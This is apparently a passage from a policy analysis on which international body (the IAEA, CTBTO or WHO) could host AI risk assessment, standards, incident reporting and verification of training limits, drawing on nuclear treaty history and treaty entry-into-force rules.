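Several governments have made commitments to more than one camp. Kazakhstan signed both the 22 leaders' call and the WAICO agreement. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the call and the San Francisco Declaration. These commitments don't require much of them yet. If the United States or China opposed a particular host, some of these governments might decide that good relations with that country mattered more than their commitments.

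### OpenAI's proposal and the UN's appeal

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an IAEA-like authority that would inspect AI systems and restrict their deployment. In May 2026, the company instead supported a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policy on risky uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The reported 2026 proposal does not include powers to inspect systems or restrict their deployment.

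The reduced powers and American leadership would both make the plan easier for the United States to accept. But American leadership is a serious obstacle for China, which says it wants AI governance centred on the UN and has just founded its own organization, WAICO, in Shanghai. The United States is just as unlikely to join WAICO. An existing host has an advantage because neither government would have to join an organization the other had founded to lead on AI. The United States did much to create the IAEA, but China has been a member for more than forty years and in practice always has a seat on its Board.

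On 23 November 2026, Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He was speaking at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. At the close of the summit, he made the more modest request that member states begin discussions on such a framework.

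Participants in the summit looked for principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems; it was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the framework should help each country build its own ways to assess and manage risks. He noted that rich countries have about 500 teams able to respond to incidents, while low-income countries have six. For many poorer governments, practical help in building this capacity may be the main reason to accept a host. The IAEA's founders made a similar offer when they combined inspections with help in using nuclear technology.

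Guterres did not name an organization to provide the oversight. He has called the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, concentrated in two countries and a few companies, "an extremely dangerous development", but he cannot make either country negotiate. Trump rejected "globalist regulation" four days before the Bridgetown appeal. China might support a framework that left each state to regulate itself, but whether it would accept independent oversight of its companies is much less certain.

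### The next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to continue the appeal. He has promised to advise that person to pay special attention to AI. The successor will also inherit the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments, companies and civil society that first met in Geneva in July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that building on this work will be one of the next Secretary-General's main tasks.

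Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is the candidate for UN secretary-general whose opinion matters most for the choice of host. At a debate in July he said that some people wanted an IAEA for AI, but that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made this difficult. Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race* quotes him as preferring a "collaborative platform" on which countries would define rules together without stifling innovation. His reasoning resembles Chatham House's 2023 objection and, like it, is weakest for the largest models, whose training needs huge numbers of chips. He was also campaigning for the votes of governments that dislike regulation. Still, a proposal to give the IAEA an AI function could not count on his support.

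Other candidates have been less specific. Olara Otunnu of Uganda proposed a special body to oversee the UN's own work on AI, which might develop safety and governance frameworks, according to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana spoke mainly about young people's fears for their jobs. Michelle Bachelet of Chile, who has since withdrawn, wanted the Secretary-General to bring governments, companies and researchers together and favoured clear rules that also encouraged innovation. None of them suggested the CTBTO or the WHO in these remarks.

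No candidate to succeed Guterres had enough support by the Security Council's tenth straw poll on 30 November, according to leaked results in Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes, with one permanent member against her. Grossi had fallen to seven votes, with three permanent members against him. Diario El Zonda's *Grossi sigue segundo en la ONU, con más rechazo de potencias* cites diplomats' accounts that the Trump administration backs him, but the ballots are secret.

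Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, raised the possibility of an interim UN chief if the Security Council could not agree. The National's *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (2026) reports that he had earlier said Washington wanted someone who could reform the UN and be a "major player" in bringing peace. He did not mention AI in those remarks. An interim chief would have little authority to press governments on a framework, and the year that Guterres set would already have started.

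### Likely answers by body and function

The United States officially rejects centralized control of AI by international bodies and regards itself as having left the WHO. China officially supports discussing an institution within the UN framework. The two countries have agreed to talk about AI risks and to alert each other to incidents. The table below is inferred from these stated positions and each government's record, and assumes that the present American and Chinese governments stay in office. For the WHO, it covers only AI that affects health.

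| AI function | IAEA | CTBTO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | US unlikely; China probably | US unlikely; China possibly | US no; China probably |
| Standard setting | US unlikely; China possibly | Both unlikely | US no; China probably |
| Incident notification | Both possibly, for civilian incidents | Both unlikely | US no; China possibly |
| Verification of agreed limits | Both unlikely, except at sites they choose | Both unlikely, except by remote monitoring | US no; China unlikely |

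The likely positions of the United States and China are clearest for the WHO. The American government is very unlikely to accept an AI role for the WHO, which it accuses of serving hostile countries, although it might send scientists to individual meetings. China's growing influence in the WHO gives it reason to support new work there, but its record on COVID-19 data makes it doubtful that it would promptly report an embarrassing accident with medical AI.

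*The CTBTO* gives every member the same data and leaves the verdict to governments, which suits both the United States and China. If they ever agreed to limit AI training, they might accept remote monitoring on these terms. But the present American administration is not seeking to ratify the test ban. In the 1990s both countries also opposed combining the ban's monitoring with the IAEA's work, which suggests that they prefer to keep such tasks separate. China might tolerate AI assessment at the CTBTO, but has no obvious reason to prefer that to assessment by the UN's panel.

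*The IAEA* is the most likely of the three to be accepted by both the United States and China, though the prospects for anything binding are poor. Washington would probably object to AI assessment at the IAEA for the reasons it gave against the UN panel. Incident notification is more promising. Both countries have joined the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, under which they notify the IAEA or the affected states of civilian accidents that could spread across borders. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and both governments would surely want the same exemption for military AI. They would also probably want to test their own channel first.

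Neither the United States nor China would want the IAEA's Board to judge its compliance. They might at most accept something like their present nuclear safeguards, under which each chooses the civilian facilities that inspectors may visit. Inspecting data centres chosen in this way would let the agency's staff learn how to inspect them. It could not show that either country was keeping to a limit, because a government that meant to break the limit would use a data centre it had not listed.

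## Whether a host needs every leading AI power from the start

The United States has left the WHO, the test ban treaty binds neither the United States nor China, and neither country would want the IAEA's Board to judge its AI companies. A critic could conclude that all three bodies are unfit to take on AI work. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An AI function works only if it covers the states whose companies train the strongest models, which today means the United States and China.
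2. A body covers a state only if the state belongs to it, its rules bind the state, and the state accepts its decisions.
3. Neither the IAEA, the CTBTO nor the WHO meets all these conditions for both the United States and China.
4. Therefore none of them is a fit host for an AI function.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the claim about the three existing bodies is largely true. But the argument treats "works" and "covers" as all-or-nothing, when an assessment can be partly informed and a state can follow rules it never signed. It also overlooks that a state missing at the start may join later, much as the Soviet Union returned to the WHO in the 1950s.

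### What each AI function loses without a leading power

*Scientific assessment* can do without a leading power's data, at least for a while. In November 2023 the British government, backed by 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI from a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The team relied on published sources and could not use classified or company data, which an absent United States or China would withhold. Even so, it produced an interim version in about six months. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes that version as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of these risks.

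Including every government slows a report down. Representatives of 195 states approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and a full cycle of its reports typically takes five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend two AI reports, a slow one from the UN with deep government involvement and a yearly one on advanced AI led by independent scientists. They suggest the network of national AI safety institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Science Council as possible hosts for the yearly report. It would not have to wait for US or Chinese approval, but both governments would find it easier to ignore.

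For *standard setting*, the damage from a leading power's absence depends on what the standard is for. A health ministry that buys only software tested to a common standard benefits whether or not the United States helped to write it. But a standard that restricts sales can fail because of one outsider. In 1978 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to require IAEA safeguards on their exports, according to the CIA's *China* (1985), a report on Chinese nuclear trade. China, which was not among them, began exporting in 1981 without adopting those rules, so buyers who disliked the suppliers' conditions could turn to China instead. Similarly, if governments agreed on which customers may use AI models that can help design pathogens, a company in a country outside the agreement could sell to the customers they had excluded.

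*Incident notification* is worth having even without every leading AI power, though it becomes more useful with each member that reports. If fifty countries joined without the United States, they could still warn one another about AI failures in their hospitals, banks and power grids. They would miss accidents inside American laboratories, which may be the most important ones.

The critic is right that a host verifying agreed limits needs every leading AI power from the start. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese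 model DeepSeek-V3 required. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

These estimates are rough, but one can accept the reasoning behind them without sharing the institute's fears. A limit that leaves out a country able to exceed it only delays the result it was meant to prevent. So the United States and China could start a limit on their own, but they would have to bring in other capable states within a few years.

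### China and France as late joiners

Major powers have sometimes stayed outside a nuclear organization or treaty and joined later. China joined the IAEA only in 1984, and China and France, both nuclear powers, stayed out of the NPT until 1992.

China did harm while it was outside the IAEA. The CIA's *China's Entry into the IAEA* (1983), a memo written days before the vote on its admission, reports that China had sold enriched uranium and heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, to Argentina and South Africa without safeguards. China asked customers only to promise peaceful use and had no inspection rights to check whether they kept that promise. Hu (1994), a political scientist writing in *The Nonproliferation Review*, reports that China also supplied heavy water to India, helped Pakistan acquire technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium, and provided a research reactor to Algeria.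 The reactor deal, agreed in 1983, stayed secret until 1991.

China's conduct improved after 1984. The CIA knew of no unsafeguarded Chinese exports in 1985 and thought the 1984 exports had fulfilled contracts signed before China joined the IAEA. It warned, however, that its information was fragmentary. China agreed with Brazil to put their nuclear trade under safeguards, accepted inspections of equipment it imported from Japan, and offered to open some of its own civilian plants to inspection.

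IAEA membership required none of this, because under the Statute, safeguards are compulsory only for projects that the agency supports. China had joined partly to quieten criticism of its sales and partly in the hope of buying American nuclear technology. Its new export policy was therefore part of a wider bargain, in which the prospect of trade probably mattered as much as membership.

China's controls on nuclear exports still had gaps after it joined the NPT, a binding treaty. Two years after it joined, Hu found that it still had no law on nuclear exports. Its general list of controlled goods included heavy water, which it classed as a chemical, but no other nuclear material. In 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, China reportedly sold Pakistan ring magnets, a part used in uranium centrifuges, without safeguards.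 The American government decided sanctions were not warranted.

France did roughly the reverse, keeping to the NPT's main rule without joining the treaty. French officials objected that the treaty would entrench the superpowers' nuclear monopoly, but they also wanted West Germany to remain without nuclear weapons and needed American nuclear material for their civilian programme. According to *A project that, in its letter if not its spirit*, a Wilson Center study of French archives, France therefore chose not to veto a Security Council resolution that accompanied the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* records France's promise to behave "exactly as the States adhering to the Treaty".

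France broadly kept its word. In the 1970s it agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium, but the treaty would have allowed these sales because the plants would have been under safeguards. Both deals later collapsed. In 1978 France joined the other suppliers in adopting the stricter export rules.

So a state may follow rules without being legally bound by them, and it may also evade rules that bind it. Membership and legal duties make good conduct more likely, but the critic is wrong to treat them as the only form of coverage. A promise like the French one would provide less assurance for AI, because other governments would be much less likely to notice a training run inside an American or Chinese data centre than a shipment of reactor parts. Even such a shipment could take eight years to notice, as the Algerian deal shows. A state's promise to behave like a member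 therefore cannot replace inspections as a means of verification.

#### What waiting would have cost

The NPT needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, and it took effect in March 1970 with 46 parties. China and France, the other two nuclear powers, did not join until 1992. If the treaty had required all five, and China and France had joined no sooner, it would have taken effect 22 years later. During those 22 years, the IAEA inspected the nuclear material of a growing number of countries that had promised not to build bombs.

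The treaty's growth also put pressure on the holdouts. When France announced in June 1991 that it would join, the Los Angeles Times (1991) observed that this left China the only major nuclear power outside a treaty with more than 140 signatories. China joined in March 1992, five months before France completed its accession. By 1995 the treaty had 178 parties, according to the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000).

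China came late to the IAEA and wanted a permanent place on the Board, but in 1983 no seat was free. The CIA expected no permanent member to give up its seat, and India refused to move to a regional seat because it would look like a demotion. Western governments could accept one extra seat, but a second would have left them unable to block decisions that needed a two-thirds majority. China got its place, and the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* list it as a Board member continuously since 1984. If the founders of an AI body expect China or the United States to join later, they could avoid this quarrel by leaving a seat open.

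These cases are only partly encouraging. The NPT began with both superpowers as members, so it is a precedent for starting without China or France, but not for starting without the strongest power. Damage also spreads faster in AI. China's help to Pakistan took years to matter, whereas a company outside an agreement could publish a powerful model in an afternoon, and nobody could recall the copies. Scher and colleagues concede that this is true of existing models. They count between 50 and 100 trained above their proposed limit by mid-2025, many of them free to download, and would try only to stop people from making large changes to them.

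### An agreement with its own members

One remedy for a membership gap is for states to negotiate a separate AI agreement, with its own parties, council and voting rules, and pay the host organization's staff to do the work.

The NPT's parties left inspections to the IAEA, although the treaty and the agency have never had the same members. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety goes further in separating the treaty from the agency. Its parties review one another's reactors at their own meetings, and the IAEA provides the secretariat. An AI agreement should also leave reviews to its parties, because disputes about compliance with the NPT still go to the IAEA's Board, where China has good reason to distrust the majority.

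The draft by Scher and colleagues describes a council that both leading powers might accept. The United States and China would be its only members at first. They would decide by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. Any training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Both governments would receive everything the staff learned and check it against their own intelligence. Taiwan would accept inspections without being a party, as it does under its nuclear arrangement. The draft creates a new technical body, but the staff could in principle belong to an existing organization.

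This design answers the complaint that hostile majorities would judge a great power, but it has serious drawbacks. An inspection of a suspicious site needs the consent of the whole council, so if the United States accused China of hiding a data centre, China could vote against the inspection. The United States would then have to rely on its spies, and the draft allows it to respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Other countries would have even less protection, because they would have to obey the limits and open their data centres, while the two council members could amend the agreement without their consent. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, even though it offered better terms than these.

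A separate agreement would leave some obstacles at the host. The IAEA's members might still have to amend its Statute before its staff could inspect data centres, even if somebody else paid for the inspections. An agreement on AI in health would let the United States take part without rejoining the WHO, but an administration that accuses the WHO of serving hostile countries would be unlikely to trust its staff.

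### Separate money and a gradual start

An AI function could also have its own budget. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) asked for stable funding that would leave the panel's analysis fully independent. The group included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The proposal listed the source of the money among the questions still to settle.

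Scher and colleagues would have the council's members fund the budget, at first the United States and China alone. The two governments that most needed monitoring could then leave the inspectors short of money by paying late, as they already do at the IAEA. Spreading the cost over all the parties and collecting a year's expenses in advance would be safer. Separate accounts would also prevent a dispute over AI from reducing the money for nuclear inspections, unless a government withheld both payments.

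A more promising remedy is to start with assessment and add verification later. Suleyman and colleagues proposed a panel that would at first only establish facts, and they thought its success could prepare the way for further cooperation. This approach fits how governments have behaved so far. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the main AI initiatives grew within small existing groups but stayed open to interested outsiders, including China, while universal efforts around the UN produced few concrete results.

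Scher and colleagues describe a longer path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, then open secure channels and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and the location of their data centres. They would also warn each other before large training runs. Next, they would negotiate binding limits while testing ways to check how chips are used. The incident channel of September 2026 would belong near the beginning of this path.

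A gradual start could also discourage companies from sharing information. Companies may share sensitive results with an assessor precisely because it cannot punish them. Suleyman and colleagues wanted their panel to protect trade secrets and avoid acquiring any regulatory power, so that all the major companies would feel comfortable giving it detailed information. If companies know that the assessors will later become inspectors, they have reason to hold back from the start. The host could reduce this fear by giving verification to a separate department with no access to the assessors' files. Inspectors would then be unable to use some relevant evidence, but without this separation companies might provide much less of it.

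Nothing guarantees that the later steps will follow, either. The CTBTO, for example, has been preparing for inspections for thirty years. Assessment should therefore be worth doing even if verification never comes.

### Whether a new organization would face the same refusals

States could found a new organization to avoid the problems of existing ones. One objection is that governments that refuse to cooperate in existing bodies would also refuse in a new one. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil makes this case against a general AI agency, which he expects to struggle with the competing priorities and political values of the UN's members. He cites a 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons. It was not binding and only stressed the need to understand and address the problem, yet India, Russia and three other countries voted against it, and eight more, including China and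 Israel, abstained. He would rather give specific AI tasks to existing UN bodies.

Supporters of a new organization can reply that it would at least not inherit old disputes. Governments would not blame it for the WHO's handling of COVID-19, the IAEA's referral of Iran, or the amendment on IAEA Board seats that has been stalled since 1999. This is a good reply when a government objects to the host itself, as in much of the US case against the WHO.

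Creating a new body does little to answer states that object to being overseen at all. The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, even though the panel was entirely new. Taiwan's status would also cause trouble in any new body that China joined.

WAICO, which China created, suggests that a new organization also brings new disputes. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared 15 international AI bodies and agreements. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored each body or agreement by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's AI panel and dialogue 0, and the G7's code of conduct −1.5. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had to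 judge WAICO by its founding statements and several of the others by negotiated texts. But it supports the view that governments disagree about what an AI body is for, as well as where to put it.

A new body also takes time to build. Guey and colleagues checked each arrangement for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. In June 2026, almost a year after its announcement, WAICO had one of these five features. The founding agreement signed in July will have filled some of the gaps. An AI agreement with its own council but an existing secretariat would have much of the advantage of a fresh start without first needing to recruit staff and find a building.

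### Three entry rules for an AI agreement

Any separate agreement would need a rule for when it takes effect, and this rule decides how much a missing power matters. Suppose states agreed on a treaty that limits large training runs and had to choose between three rules:

- a named list of ten states, including the United States and China, which must all ratify
- ratification by any 50 states
- ratification by 50 states that together hold at least 55% of the world's AI computing capacity

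The table uses the shares given earlier: 72% for the United States, about 10% for China and 18% for everyone else. Each percentage in the table is the largest share that the treaty's parties could hold.

| Entry rule | United States stays out | China stays out | Both stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named states | Never takes effect | Never takes effect | Never takes effect |
| Any 50 states | Takes effect, covering up to 28% | Takes effect, covering up to 90% | Takes effect, covering up to 18% |
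| 50 states with 55% of capacity | Never takes effect | Takes effect, covering up to 90% | Never takes effect |

**A named list** of ten states that must all ratify guarantees that a treaty in force covers every state that matters, but it gives each of the ten a veto. If each state had a 90% chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance of all ten ratifying would be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. For a list of 44, as in the test ban treaty, it would be about 1%. In practice, governments influence one another's decisions, so the odds could be better if rivals ratified together, or worse if each waited for the others.

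A treaty is most likely to take effect if the rule requires ratification by any 50 states. That rule is also the least likely to produce a useful limit, because the first 50 to ratify might have almost no advanced chips between them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how such a rule can still draw in great powers. It needed 65 ratifications to enter into force. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) reports that Hungary supplied the 65th on 31 October 1996, which started a 180-day countdown. At that point neither the United States nor Russia, the only two countries that admitted to having chemical weapons, had ratified. Once the convention was in force, countries that had not joined would have no say in setting up its inspectorate and would face limits on trade in some chemicals. The United States ratified days before the deadline.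 Russia missed it, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997), but had ratified by 5 November 1997, when Clinton's *Statement on Russian Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) put the total at 104 countries.

The American and Russian governments already supported the convention, but opposition in their parliaments held them back. The countdown helped them overcome it. A countdown would do much less to move a president who rejects the whole idea of international control. The members of an AI treaty without the United States would also have less to threaten it with, since American companies already own most of the chips. They could refuse to buy AI services from countries outside the treaty, but they would harm themselves considerably by doing so.

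**The rule with a share of computing capacity** resembles the one in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. To take effect, Kyoto needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with about 36%, rejected the protocol in 2001, it could take effect only if Russia, with 17%, ratified it. Russia did so in November 2004, after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect the following February.

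If the same 55% threshold applied to AI computing capacity, the United States could block a treaty alone. A country can do this if its share exceeds what the rule allows to be missing, which here is 45%. No country had that much of Kyoto's emissions, but the United States has far more than that of AI computing capacity. China, with about 10%, could not block the treaty alone. The threshold would have to be 28% or lower to give neither country a veto, and above 90% to give China one. A threshold above 90% would also let a few medium-sized AI powers block the treaty together.

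Uncertainty about the figures hardly changes who would hold a veto. China's share could be as high as 15%, but that would still not give it a veto under a 55% threshold. The United States would lose its veto only if its share fell below 45%. Governments would still argue over the numbers, because the best figures for AI chips come from a private research group and change every quarter, whereas Kyoto used emissions from a fixed past year.

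China's lack of a formal veto also matters less in practice. The United States is very unlikely to accept a limit on its own companies that Chinese companies don't face, so it would probably refuse to ratify until China did. The treaty would then stay out of force whatever percentages the rule required. For a limit on training, a rule that reflected this would require ratification by both countries and a number of others, as the NPT did with three named states and 40 more, without giving any other country a veto.

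The other AI functions do not need such a strict rule. States could put assessment, standards and incident reports in a general agreement that took effect after any 50 ratifications, and put limits on training in a separate protocol that took effect only once the United States and China had ratified it. That might take decades, but the 50 states would meanwhile have a working contact point and a yearly report. The United States or China could also join the general agreement without accepting any inspections.
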